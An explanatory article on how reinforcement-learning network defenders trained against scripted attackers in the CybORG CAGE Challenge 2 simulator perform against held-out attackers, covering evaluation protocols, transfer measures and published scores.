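# How learned network defenders perform against attackers they did not train on

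## How a network defender learns from a scripted attacker

Autonomous cyber defense software watches a computer network and responds to intrusions without waiting for a human analyst. One way to build it is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts toward the actions that led to higher rewards. Trial and error would disrupt a working network, so researchers train these programs in simulators. There the learned defender (the "blue agent" in most papers) plays thousands of rounds against an attacker (the "red agent"), which is usually a script of hand-written rules. Real intruders do not follow the script, so a defender also needs to handle attackers it never met in training. How well it does so depends heavily on what it learned from the script.

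Much of the evidence comes from one simulated office network, which runs in the CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym) simulator and was the setting of CAGE Challenge 2. This public competition ran from April to July 2022, according to the *cage challenge* page of TTCP, a defense-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The TTCP CAGE working group's *Call for Submissions* presented the contest as a step toward defenses that adapt at machine speed. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*, a paper from February 2026, still ranks the network among the most popular single-agent environments.

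### One episode

The network has 13 machines in three subnets, with firewalls between them. The first subnet has five user machines. The second has three enterprise servers and the machine the defender works from. The third has three ordinary hosts and the operational server, which keeps a factory running. An episode lasts 30, 50 or 100 time steps. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the organizers' own account, sets out the rules.

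At the start of the episode, the attacker already controls one user machine, User0, and the defender cannot remove it. The attacker scans the subnet to find the other user machines. It probes one of them, say User1, to learn which services are running, exploits a service to get in, and then escalates its access to root, or full administrator control. Root access on User1 lets it reach the server Enterprise1. The attacker repeats the probe, exploit and escalation on Enterprise1, then Enterprise2, and then the operational server, where it can launch Impact, the action that disrupts the factory's service.

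The defender sees none of these moves directly. At each step it receives 52 bits, four per machine, which encode whether the machine shows a scan, a fresh exploit or an older one. The signal is noisy. Most exploits have a 95% chance of being detected, according to the developer guide in the Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus* repository, and *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) explains that simulated office workers set off false alarms. The defender therefore has to act without seeing the true state of the network, a condition researchers call partial observability.

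It answers with one action per step, from a list of 145. Monitor sweeps the whole network. Analyze inspects one machine closely. Remove throws out an intruder who has ordinary access but fails against one with root, whereas Restore resets the machine and works in both cases. The defender can also plant one of eight decoys, fake services that make an exploit aimed at them fail. (Analyze, Remove, Restore and the eight decoys each need a target, which gives 11 × 13 = 143 actions; Monitor and Sleep, the choice to do nothing, complete the list.)

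The attacker and defender choose their actions at the same time, so the defender cannot wait to see the attacker's move. The Alan Turing Institute's guide lists which action takes precedence when both target the same machine. An exploit overrides a decoy placed in the same step, so the defender has to place the decoy earlier. An escalation overrides a Remove, but a Restore overrides an escalation.

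Every reward is zero or negative. Kiely and colleagues give the reward for a single step as:

R = −0.1 × (H − 1) − V − Restore − 10 × Impact

Here H is the number of ordinary hosts on which the attacker has root, and subtracting 1 cancels the permanent foothold on User0. V is the number of servers on which the attacker has root. Restore equals 1 if the defender used that action, which is penalized because resetting a machine interrupts legitimate work. Impact equals 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The score is the sum over the episode. A perfect score is 0, which is possible only if the attacker never gains root beyond its foothold and the defender never uses Restore.

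### B-line and Meander

The competition supplied two working attackers, and entrants trained against the same scripts that the organizers used for scoring. A third, Sleep, never attacks. It tests whether the defender can leave a quiet network alone, and almost every entry scored 0 against it.

B-line starts with knowledge of the network's layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. It goes to Enterprise1 if it enters through User1 or User2, and to Enterprise0 if it enters through User3 or User4. Both routes then run through Enterprise2 to the operational server. B-line never touches the three ordinary hosts beside that server. Its route varies a little between episodes, and *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) describes it as almost optimal but randomized. B-line mainly needs to remember its place in the sequence.

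Meander starts without knowing the network's layout. It tries to get root on every machine in a subnet before moving to the next. At each step it takes the first type of action available in a fixed order: Impact, scanning a subnet, scanning a machine, escalating privileges, and exploiting a machine. Within each type, it picks the option that became available earliest. Wolk and colleagues point out that Meander keeps a list of machines it has exploited and does not exploit them again, even after the defender cleans them, unless its most recent attempt failed.

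Wolk and colleagues reproduce the organizers' published scores for four simple defenders. The figures below are average scores per episode, and the total sums the results across attackers and episode lengths.

| Defender | B-line, 30 steps | B-line, 50 | B-line, 100 | Meander, 30 steps | Meander, 50 | Meander, 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with PPO | −8.75 | −14.92 | −30.19 | −7.31 | −12.04 | −22.21 | −95.47 |
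| Restore only | −58.33 | −93.05 | −184.34 | −44.29 | −85.75 | −192.63 | −823.89 |
| Random actions | −154.06 | −347.10 | −726.92 | −33.43 | −171.49 | −566.41 | −2015.61 |
| No action | −218.65 | −480.17 | −1134.03 | −39.31 | −267.60 | −972.43 | −3112.20 |

In the bottom row, an idle defender facing B-line loses about 13.1 points per step between steps 50 and 100. Impact accounts for 10 of these, the three servers B-line holds for 3, and a user machine for 0.1. A competent defender loses about as many points in a whole 100-step episode as it would from one or two steps of Impact. The winning entry, which guessed which script it faced and switched to a matching policy, scored between −14.01 and −13.51 against B-line over 100 steps and between −16.84 and −16.35 against Meander (95% confidence intervals from Kiely and colleagues, over 1,000 episodes). A ten-point gap between two trained defenders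 is therefore large, although it is tiny compared with the gap between either of them and an idle defender.

Smaller gaps need more care, especially across papers, because the simulator has changed. Bates and colleagues list two repairs made in August 2022, after the submission deadline. One fixed an exploit that failed on User3 and User4, and the other corrected an opening observation that wrongly showed every machine as scanned. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found further faults, including a mislabeled decoy, penalties that only some exploits triggered, and exploits that were missing from the defender's observations. They released a corrected version and MiniCAGE, a rewrite that runs up to 1,000 times faster when many simulations run in parallel.

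### What training optimizes

A defender's policy maps what the defender has observed to its next action. In most of this work the policy is a neural network, usually trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains two networks together. The actor gives each available action a probability, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. After a batch of play, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. It also limits how much any one update can gain by moving away from the old policy, so that one unusual batch does not undo what the network has learned.

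The quantity that training tries to maximize is the expected score, which Bates and colleagues write as:

J(θ) = Σ_τ P(τ; θ) R(τ)

Here θ stands for the actor's weights, τ for one possible course of an episode, and R(τ) for the total reward along it. The weights enter through P(τ; θ), the probability that the episode takes that course. This probability also depends on how the attacker plays. As an example of the amount of training, *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) reports training each defender with PPO for 500,000 steps in games of 200 steps, or about 2,500 games.

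### The attacker becomes part of the environment

In CybORG the next state of the network depends on both players' actions, and the defender never observes the attacker's, as Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, stress. Suppose the network is in state s, the defender takes action a and the attacker takes action b. The simulator's own rules give T(s′|s,a,b), the probability that the network moves to state s′. If the attacker follows a fixed policy π_R, it chooses b with probability π_R(b|s). Summing over everything the attacker might do gives the transition probabilities that the defender actually experiences:

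P_R(s′|s,a) = Σ_b π_R(b|s) T(s′|s,a,b)

The attacker's action no longer appears on the left-hand side, so the defender can treat the attacker as part of an environment that responds to its action a in a regular way. Research on attacking learned game players uses the same reduction. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) reverses the roles, treating a fixed victim as part of the environment in which an attacker learns. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) concludes more generally that fixing one player's policy turns the two-player game into a standard reinforcement-learning task for the other. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) extends the result to games with partial observability.

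For example, suppose the attacker has root on User1 and has already probed Enterprise1, and the defender chooses Monitor. Let q be the probability that an exploit on Enterprise1 succeeds. B-line tries that exploit next, so Enterprise1 is compromised in this step with probability q. Meander still has user machines to take and has zero probability of choosing that exploit, so the probability is 0. The machines, the firewalls, the defender's action and T are the same in both cases, so the defender faces different dynamics only because π_R is different.

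The state s must include the attacker's memory. After a Restore on User2, the machine may look as it did before the intrusion, but Meander now has User2 on its list and will not attack it again. If s omitted the list, the same state would sometimes lead to an attack on User2 and sometimes not. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) also makes the attacker's strategy a component of the hidden state in its formal model of the challenge. If B-line is the only attacker in training, that component never varies, and the defender can reach a high score without learning to estimate it.

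### Lessons that hold for one attacker only

A defender can learn which machine a scripted attacker will target next. Against B-line, an alert on User3 is good evidence that the next target is Enterprise0, while against Meander the same alert points to whichever user machines the attacker has not yet taken. An attacker's predictability can make up for poor information. Wolk and colleagues trained a comparison defender that had no false or missing alerts and knew which attacker it faced. Their best competition entry had neither advantage, yet over 100 steps it scored better than the comparison defender against B-line (−11.50 versus −14.94), though worse against Meander (−19.45 versus −15.18). They attribute the first result to B-line's fixed path, which is easier to anticipate. However, the comparison defender was also a simpler model that used mostly default training settings, which may have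 affected the results.

A defender can also learn an attacker's timing. An idle defender scores −218.65 over 30 steps against B-line, which implies that B-line first launches Impact at around step 15 when unopposed. Against Meander, the idle defender scores −39.31 over the same 30 steps, which leaves room for about three steps of Impact at most. A defender trained only against Meander could therefore spend its early steps on the user subnet and turn to the servers later without losing many points. Against B-line, that schedule would protect the operational server too late. Even a short delay can make a decoy useless, because a decoy doesn't stop an exploit that arrives in the same step.

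The defender also has to choose which decoys to deploy. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined two competition entries and found that decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access immediately. But each decoy imitates a particular service and catches only the exploit aimed at that service. A fake Apache web server catches one type of web exploit, while the Femitter decoy, a fake file-transfer server, catches FTP directory traversal. No decoy in the simulator catches SQL injection, an attack on databases. The scripted attackers choose exploits using a ranking written into the simulator's code, so a defender can learn which decoy works on each machine without learning anything general about deception, and an attacker with a different ranking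 could use an exploit that the decoy doesn't catch.

The competition produced some direct evidence that defenders adjust to the attacker in this way. Kiely and colleagues counted how often the second-placed entry, a group of PPO policies that vote on each action, used each type of action. Against B-line, it relied heavily on Femitter decoys. Against Meander, it used many kinds of decoy and used Restore more often. The network's layout probably explains the reliance on Femitter against B-line, because every B-line route passes through Enterprise2, which accepts only that decoy. Meander attacks many more machines, which accept different decoys. This explanation is an inference, since the counts do not show where or when the defender placed each decoy, and Kiely and colleagues warn that their charts cannot capture specific behaviors.

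Designers can also build their knowledge of the scripts into a defender. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues drew state diagrams of the attackers' behavior, looked for points where a defender could intervene, and used what they found to design their models. A defender built this way depends on the scripts through both its architecture and its training.

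## How to test a defender on attackers it has not met

A new attacker changes the dynamics a defender faces even when every machine stays the same, so a fair test has to keep some attackers out of training. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, formalize this requirement by treating network defense as a family of environments that differ in a parameter called the context. They split the possible contexts into non-overlapping training and test sets, and seek the policy that earns the most reward in the test contexts after learning only from the training contexts.

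Their context can include the network as well as the attacker. To isolate the attacker, write the context as a pair (n, A), where n is the network and A is the attacker, and use the same n throughout:

Training contexts: (n, A) with A ∈ Train

Test contexts: (n, A) with A ∈ Test, where Train ∩ Test = ∅

Each member of Test is a held-out attacker. If the defender's policy stays frozen during the test, the result measures zero-shot transfer. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) made a clean split of this kind for programs that attack networks. The team trained agents on five versions of a network that differed only in their address ranges, tested them on a sixth, and allowed only the meta-learning agent to adapt during the test. Even this small change significantly worsened the performance of some of the adaptive methods.

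The more the held-out attackers differ from the training attackers, the more informative the test is. If a defender trained against B-line, a copy of B-line that makes one random move in a hundred would count as held out but would test almost nothing new.

Entrants in CAGE Challenge 2 trained against the same attacker scripts used for scoring, so their scores do not come from such a split. The scored episodes differed from training only in their random events, such as which exploits succeeded. A good score therefore shows that a defender can handle new random events against attackers it trained on. Kiely and colleagues warn that a policy trained against one attacker performs poorly against others.

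### Four protocols, from mildest to most severe

In cross-evaluation, the researcher trains one defender on each known attacker script and tests every defender against every script, so no new attackers are needed. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) did this in MiniCAGE, the fast rewrite of the CAGE network, for *SoK*, a review of common mistakes in reinforcement learning for security. The table gives the average scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

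| Defender trained on | Against B-line | Against Meander | Against a mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Both | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

Each specialist does much worse against the other's attacker than the other specialist does. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) reports far milder results for its own defender, which scored −15.93 ± 5.24 when trained on Meander and tested on B-line, and −20.76 ± 14.52 for the reverse. The two experiments used different defenders and different versions of the simulator, so the scores are not directly comparable. They do suggest that the loss depends on the defender's design and training as well as on the pair of attackers.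 Cross-evaluation can reveal that a defender relies on the script of the attacker it trained on, but it provides little evidence about attackers in general, because B-line and Meander share the same actions and the same ranking of exploits.

A researcher can also change one property of a known script and trace any fall in the defender's score to that property. For example, RandomMeander may attack the same machine twice, and other variants run Meander and B-line at half speed. Samaddar and colleagues describe RedSwitch, which starts as Meander and changes to B-line after a random number of steps. But these altered attackers still follow a script and do not look for the defender's weaknesses.

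Giving the attacker new actions is a harsher test, because the defender's alerts and decoys may not cover them. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) concerns defense against attackers whose capabilities evolve. A defender may score low against an attacker with new actions because its policy failed to transfer or because it has no action that stops the new attack. Training another defender on the new attacker helps separate these causes. If that defender also does badly, the policy's failure to transfer is probably not the main problem.

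The most severe test is to freeze the finished defender and train an attacker against it. *Competitive RL for ACO*, a thesis from the Royal Military College of Canada, justifies this test on the grounds that a defender trained against a fixed set of opponents will not stay strong against every other possible opponent. A trained attacker can find weaknesses that no script's designer thought of. If it finds none, the defender may be sound, or the attacker may have trained too briefly or had too few actions. Each defender also needs its own trained attacker, because reusing an attacker trained against one defender gives the next defender an unfair advantage.

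### Measures

Let J(D, A) be the average score of defender D against attacker A. Suppose that D trained on attacker T and now faces the held-out attacker H, and let D_H be a defender trained on H. The main measures are:

Raw score change = J(D, H) − J(D, T)

Percentage change = 100 × [J(D, H) − J(D, T)] / |J(D, T)|

Transfer gap = J(D_H, H) − J(D, H)

Attacker success rate = (episodes in which the attacker reaches its goal) / (all episodes)

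Exploitability = b − J(D, BR(D))

In the last formula, BR(D) is the best-response attacker, which drives D's score as low as possible, and b is a stated baseline.

These measures can rank the same defenders differently. In McFadden and colleagues' table, the B-line specialist loses 85.1 points (448%) when it faces Meander instead of B-line, while the Meander specialist loses only 18.0 points (30%) when it faces B-line instead of Meander. The Meander specialist looks much more robust on raw or percentage change, but the B-line specialist has the smaller transfer gap, at 43.1 points compared with 60.0. The Meander specialist's raw change is small mainly because its score was already poor against its own attacker.

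A badly trained D_H makes the transfer gap look smaller than it is. The Meander specialist, which scored −61.0, may have been badly trained. One PPO entry in the CAGE competition scored about −22 against Meander over 100 steps, although in the original simulator. If a better Meander specialist was possible, the B-line specialist's true gap is larger than 43.1.

Attacker success rate measures how often the attacker succeeds, which the score alone does not show. Under the CAGE reward, ten uses of Restore carry the same penalty as one disruption of the factory, so two defenders with equal scores may not have protected the network equally well. But the success rate leaves out the penalties for defensive actions and counts a brief success the same as a long one. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording which machines the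 attacker hits, how often and with what kind of attack, alongside the reward.

Exploitability depends on the baseline b, which can be the defender's score against its training attacker or the value of the game, the best average score that any defender could guarantee against every attacker. Results that use different baselines are not comparable. In practice, BR(D) is the attacker that training found, and a stronger one may exist. For a fixed b, measured exploitability is therefore a lower bound on true exploitability, apart from sampling error.

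### Why a test needs two reference defenders

The scores in this table are invented. The defender under test trained on a fast attacker, and the held-out attacker is slower.

| Defender (invented scores) | Fast attacker | Slow attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | −900 | −400 |
| Trained on the fast attacker | −10 | −40 |
| Trained on the slow attacker | −60 | −6 |

The slow attacker is easier to defend against than the fast one. It does less than half as much damage to an idle network, and a defender trained on it scores −6 against it, while a defender trained on the fast attacker scores −10 against the fast attacker. Yet the defender under test drops from −10 against the fast attacker to −40 against the slow one. Someone who saw only those last two scores might conclude that the slow attacker is more dangerous.

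Comparison with the idle defender corrects that impression and gives the loss a scale. Against the slow attacker, the idle defender scores −400 and the defender trained on that attacker scores −6, so the best available improvement over doing nothing is 394 points. The defender under test scores −40, which achieves 360 of those points, or 91%. The remaining 34 points are the transfer gap, and the trained defender's score shows that they were avoidable. If the trained defender had scored −38, the gap would have been 2 points, and the fall to −40 would have had little to do with unfamiliarity.

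Real experiments contain similar reversals. Wolk and colleagues found that B-line did the most damage to their simple baselines, followed by Meander and then RandomMeander. The order was reversed for their trained defenders. In Mern, Hatch and colleagues (2021), *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems*, a defender taking random actions did slightly better against a new, less cautious attacker than against the original one. Which attacker is harder also varies among trained defenders. Over 100 steps, one PPO entry in Kiely and colleagues' results scored about −54 against B-line and −29 against Meander, while a hierarchical entry scored about −17 against B-line and −58 against Meander.

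An untrained baseline can also show that a defender has lost nearly everything it learned. When King and colleagues shuffled the order in which the simulator listed the machines, one of their defenders fell to a total score of −1,950.72, close to the score of about −1,999 for random actions.

Percentages become unreliable when the original score is close to zero, as good CAGE scores are. In the invented example, the defender's 30-point loss is a 300% decline. A better defender that fell from −2 to −32 would also lose 30 points, but its decline would be 1,500%. The same problem affects King and colleagues' worst-case figure, a 1,982% drop for the competition winner against a half-speed attacker. A drop of that size would take the winner's 100-step score against Meander from −16.60 to about −346, or its 30-step score from −5.64 to about −117.

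### How a test can give the wrong answer

The same reinforcement learning method can produce quite different policies depending on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the course of its exploration. Running more episodes with one trained defender does not measure this variation. Kiely and colleagues' narrow intervals come from 1,000 episodes with one submitted defender, so they apply to that defender, not to the training method. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security and found that 38 did not analyze variation across training runs and 6 did so only partially. They recommend at least 5 independent runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

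Researchers also need intervals to judge how well a table supports a difference between two defenders. McFadden and colleagues write that their defender trained on both scripts beat the specialists against mixed attackers, but it led the B-line specialist by 1.2 points, and their intervals overlap almost completely. The evidence is much stronger that it beat each specialist against the attacker unfamiliar to that specialist, because those intervals do not overlap.

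Which defender scores best can depend on the type of average used. *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) tested defenders against a ransomware attacker that tries to control 80% of a network and an attacker that tries to get data from one valuable machine. A defender with a hierarchy of policies had the best mean score, 383.28. By the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores, a single policy trained on both attackers scored best, with −326.01 to the hierarchical defender's −369.52.

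The rules of their game help to explain the reversal. A win earns the defender 5,000 points, a loss earns none, and the defender's actions deduct points either way, so wins are the highest scores. The hierarchical defender won 17.6% of its games on average. When a defender wins less than a quarter of its games, the interquartile mean discards every win and measures only how many points its actions deducted in games it lost. The ordinary mean keeps the wins but depends heavily on a few of them. Galinkin and colleagues also report win rates, which are clearer. No defender won more than 4.6% of its games against the data-stealing attacker.

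A held-out attacker no longer provides an unbiased test once a researcher has used it to choose among defenders. Suppose ten training runs produce equally good defenders, and measurement noise spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest score will be about 15 points above the average by luck alone. Using the same scores to choose settings or decide when to stop training causes a similar bias. Researchers can avoid this by making these choices with a third set of attackers, separate from those used in training and the final test.

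Changing the network and the attacker together makes a result hard to interpret, because an attacker's strength depends on the network. When *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* enlarged the CAGE network to 1,000 machines in ten subnets, the scores were −2.40 against Meander and −50.77 against B-line, probably because Meander, which works through one subnet at a time, rarely gets far in a network that large. King and colleagues avoid the problem by testing slower attackers on the original network and changing the network in separate experiments. Galinkin and colleagues redraw the connections of their 50-machine test network at each run, so their scores average over many networks and do not isolate the attacker's effect on any one of them.

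Simulator faults can imitate both good and bad transfer. Several of the bugs that Emerson and colleagues found in the CAGE 2 simulator affect some attackers more than others:

- Because only some exploits reliably triggered the penalty, an attacker that used others would cost the defender fewer points, and the defender would look robust.
- The missing observations made the detection rate much lower on certain machines. An attacker whose route ran through those machines would be harder to stop for reasons unrelated to its strategy.
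- The defender could not remove a Femitter decoy once it was in place. Femitter is the only decoy for Enterprise2, so the bug may have influenced what defenders learned against B-line.
- Some machines resisted exploits that should have worked on them, which could weaken an attacker that chose those exploits.

The consequences listed here are inferences, because Emerson and colleagues did not measure how much each bug changed the scores. According to the Alan Turing Institute's guide, the simulator always reported Remove as successful. A defender facing an attacker that gained root quickly would therefore have received the same report whether or not the attacker was still there.

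To check that MiniCAGE behaves like the full simulator, Emerson and colleagues ran three simple scripted defenders against B-line and Meander for 500 episodes per pair. The scores matched closely, with a correlation of 1.00. They did not test a trained defender, which might exploit smaller differences between the simulators. MiniCAGE also replaces the separate decoy actions with one action per machine that deploys the strongest decoy by default. A defender trained there has less chance to learn which decoy suits a particular attacker, so its transfer results may not hold in the full simulator.

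The order of moves can matter as much as the attacker. McFadden and colleagues trained a defender that moved before the attacker. It scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when they reversed the order for the test. That loss of 55.5 points is close to the 60.0-point transfer gap of their Meander specialist. A defender trained with the attacker moving first lost only 5.2 points when the order changed. Hicks and colleagues advise researchers who keep a turn-based simulator to test how sensitive their defenders are to the order of moves.

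### Fixed attackers in published work

McFadden and colleagues also found that 23 of the 66 papers did not address changes in conditions over time, and 13 addressed only some of these changes. The other 30 either handled them adequately or studied tasks where they did not arise. Papers most often failed to account for changes in the behavior of other actors, for example by using an attacker that never changes. McFadden and colleagues do not count fixed attackers separately.

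The count is weak evidence of how common the problem is in network defense, because only 7 of the 66 papers concern autonomous cyber defense and the review left out multi-agent reinforcement learning and purely game-theoretic work, where opponents that learn are most common. The reviewers were careful. Two assessed every paper separately, agreed on 81.5% of their initial ratings, and gave the paper the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was ambiguous. McFadden and colleagues recommend exposing defenders to changing and adaptive attackers during training, testing them against strategies they have not seen, and comparing each trained policy with random actions. In 15 of the papers, the results did not clearly show that the learned policy did better than was possible in the same environment without learning.

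Hicks and colleagues give similar advice in guidelines that grew out of a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. The researchers accept fixed attackers for early debugging, when a predictable opponent makes errors easier to find. After that, they want simulators to support attackers that act randomly, switch strategies and adapt, and, where feasible, attackers and defenders that train against each other. They also suggest considering attackers driven by large language models. These recommendations are based on experience and earlier research, not new experiments. McFadden, Foley, Bates and Hicks helped write both papers, so the agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

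Researchers still test defenders against fixed, scripted attackers partly because good attackers are hard to build. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* cites this difficulty as its reason for testing only on the attackers supplied with the challenge. MiniCAGE removes one practical obstacle because researchers can use it to train attackers as well as defenders.

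## Changing the attacker's route, pace or stealth

The simplest way to make a new attacker is to edit an existing script. The edited attacker uses the same actions on the same machines, so it tests whether the defender relied on the details of the original script. Researchers have changed the order in which an attacker visits machines, slowed the attacker down, and made its scans quieter or louder. One defender's score became about twenty times worse after such an edit, while other defenders' scores improved.

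### An attacker that returns to machines it lost

Meander does not normally return to a machine it has already exploited. Wolk and colleagues removed this restriction to create RandomMeander, which picks its targets at random from the machines it knows about. It wastes turns on machines it already controls, but it can also take back machines it has lost.

The team tested RandomMeander on its six entries to CAGE Challenge 2. All six had trained on B-line and Meander, but in different ways:

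- Tuned PPO is a single network. Each of its training episodes used B-line or Meander with equal probability.
- Transfer Learning is a single network that faced one attacker at a time, in seven stages. It spent 2.0 million steps on Meander, including the last stage, and 1.6 million on B-line.
- TL + Embedding followed a similar schedule, but each stage except the last mixed the attackers 95 to 5. It also learned a numerical representation of the available actions.
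- HPPO splits each decision between two policies. One picks the type of action and the other picks the machine. Its training rotated through B-line, Meander and the attacker that does nothing.
- Ensemble takes a vote among seven PPO networks that trained on different mixes of B-line and Meander.
- Multi-Ensemble takes a vote among five ensembles. They have 37 members between them, and some networks belong to more than one.

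The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

| Defender | Against Meander | Against RandomMeander | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | −972.43 | −794.00 | +178.43 |
| Random actions | −566.41 | −428.16 | +138.25 |
| Restore only | −192.62 | −175.22 | +17.40 |
| HPPO | −57.89 | −42.08 | +15.81 |
| TL + Embedding | −24.31 | −26.95 | −2.64 |
| Transfer Learning | −18.24 | −24.68 | −6.44 |
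| Ensemble | −19.81 | −26.34 | −6.53 |
| Multi-Ensemble | −19.45 | −26.83 | −7.38 |
| Tuned PPO | −22.82 | −37.54 | −14.72 |

All three untrained baselines did better against RandomMeander, but five of the six trained entries did worse. Tuned PPO's score worsened by 64.5%, and those of Transfer Learning and the two ensembles worsened by 33% to 38%. These percentages are large mainly because the original scores were so good. Even Tuned PPO still prevented about 95% of the damage an idle defender suffers.

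Random variation between episodes probably doesn't explain the losses of six or seven points. Each average covers 1,000 episodes, so single-episode scores would need a standard deviation of more than 70 points to produce such differences by chance. Random variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the comparison includes only one trained version of each entry.

Wolk and colleagues suggest that the entries did worse partly because they had never seen an attacker retake a machine. Another possible reason is that cleaning a machine achieves less against RandomMeander. Meander usually stays away from a user machine after being evicted, so a single Restore can protect that machine for the rest of the episode. RandomMeander can come back repeatedly, which would make more work even for a defender trained against it. The Restore-only baseline is some evidence against this explanation,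 because it evicts attackers and still did 17 points better against RandomMeander. However, it stops far fewer attacks than the trained entries do, so it may gain more from the attacker's wasted turns than it loses when the attacker retakes machines.

HPPO's improvement also has two possible explanations. Wolk and colleagues suggest that its two-level design may be more robust because it is less closely tuned to each script. But HPPO was already a poor defender against Meander, where it overused Monitor while the other five entries favored decoys. Like the untrained baselines, it may have improved only because RandomMeander wastes turns. It still had the worst score of the six against RandomMeander.

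In a separate experiment on network layout, Wolk and colleagues gave B-line more routes by connecting all four user machines to both enterprise servers. B-line then chose between the routes at random, so an alert on a user machine no longer revealed B-line's next target. The scores against Meander barely changed, since Meander takes over every user machine before moving on. The table compares the effects of the two changes over 100 steps.

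| Entry | Change when Meander became RandomMeander | Change when B-line gained routes |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned PPO | −14.7 | +0.3 |
| Multi-Ensemble | −7.4 | −7.9 |
| Ensemble | −6.5 | −8.7 |
| Transfer Learning | −6.4 | −10.0 |
| TL + Embedding | −2.6 | −17.0 |
| HPPO | +15.8 | +0.9 |

Four entries lost 8 to 17 points when B-line took new routes, which suggests they had learned to predict its next target. Tuned PPO lost the most to RandomMeander and nothing to the new routes, while TL + Embedding lost little to RandomMeander and the most to the new routes. How well a defender handles one change of route is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles another.

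### Training on one script and testing on the other

Replacing B-line with Meander, or the reverse, changes the route much more than either of these edits. King and colleagues trained graph-based defenders on one script and tested them on both. The defenders performed about as well as HPPO against the script they had not trained on. That is respectable against B-line, where HPPO scored −17.72 over 100 steps, but poor against Meander, where it scored −57.89.

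King and colleagues also found that their Meander specialist did slightly worse against Meander than a defender trained on both scripts. They suggest that training on both led to a stronger general policy. McFadden and colleagues found the opposite in their cross-evaluation, where the specialist beat the generalist by 18.2 points against Meander.

The graph-based specialists in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* did much better against the unfamiliar script, scoring −15.93 against B-line and −20.76 against Meander. The paper doesn't give either specialist's score against its own training attacker, but in another of its experiments, policies built with the competition winner's method scored −13.23 against B-line and −16.28 against Meander. With those scores as substitutes, the transfer gaps are only 2.7 and 4.5 points, compared with 60.0 and 43.1 in McFadden and colleagues' experiment.

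One possible reason is that the defender usually trains on many network layouts. If the specialists also trained this way, they could not have memorized a single path through the network. But such small gaps are hard to interpret, because the paper also reports that another variant of the same defender, trained on both attackers, scored −41.78 against B-line, 26 points worse than the variant that had not trained against B-line. The variants therefore differ by more than the estimated effect of an unfamiliar attacker.

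Wolk and colleagues listed the training mix and total competition score of each network in their ensembles. These figures give a rough idea of how much exposure to a second attacker a defender needs.

| Share of training episodes against B-line | Total scores of the networks |
|---|---|
| 25% | −79.98 |
| 50% | −72.66 to −81.46 |
| 75% | −74.29 to −109.25 |
| 95% | −117.53 and −125.68 |
| 100% | −474.30 |

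The two networks that trained against Meander in only 5% of their episodes lost about a quarter as many points as the one that never trained against it. The absence of Meander is the most likely main cause, but the comparison was not controlled. The network trained only on B-line was also smaller than the others and trained for 1.5 million steps, half as many as the two 95% networks, and other settings varied too. Shorter training alone is unlikely to explain the drop in score between 95% and 100% B-line, because four of the 50% networks trained for only 1.6 million steps and none of them scored below −81.46.

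### Attackers that pause

King and colleagues slowed both scripts down without changing their routes. At each step, the new attackers, Sleepy-B-Line and Sleepy-Meander, do nothing with probability one half and otherwise make the original script's next move. King and colleagues compare this to a defender that trained on automated attackers and then meets a slower human.

They tested two defenders without retraining either. The first was the competition winner, which has a specialist policy for each script and a rule for choosing between them. The second was a graph-based defender with a single policy, trained equally on B-line and Meander. It represents machines, files and connections as linked points, and combines information from neighboring points before choosing an action.

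The winner did worst against Sleepy-Meander, where its score dropped by 1,982% when its rule chose the B-line specialist. The graph-based defender's score against Sleepy-B-Line improved by 50%, which would take its 100-step score from −14.09 to about −7. Against Sleepy-Meander, its score improved slightly or stayed about the same.

King and colleagues credit the graph representation, which they argue produces more general policies. But choosing the wrong specialist could by itself explain the winner's collapse. Wolk and colleagues' B-line-only network scored −474.30 in total and probably lost most of those points to Meander at full speed. A B-line specialist can therefore lose hundreds of points to an attacker that follows Meander's route, whatever its pace.

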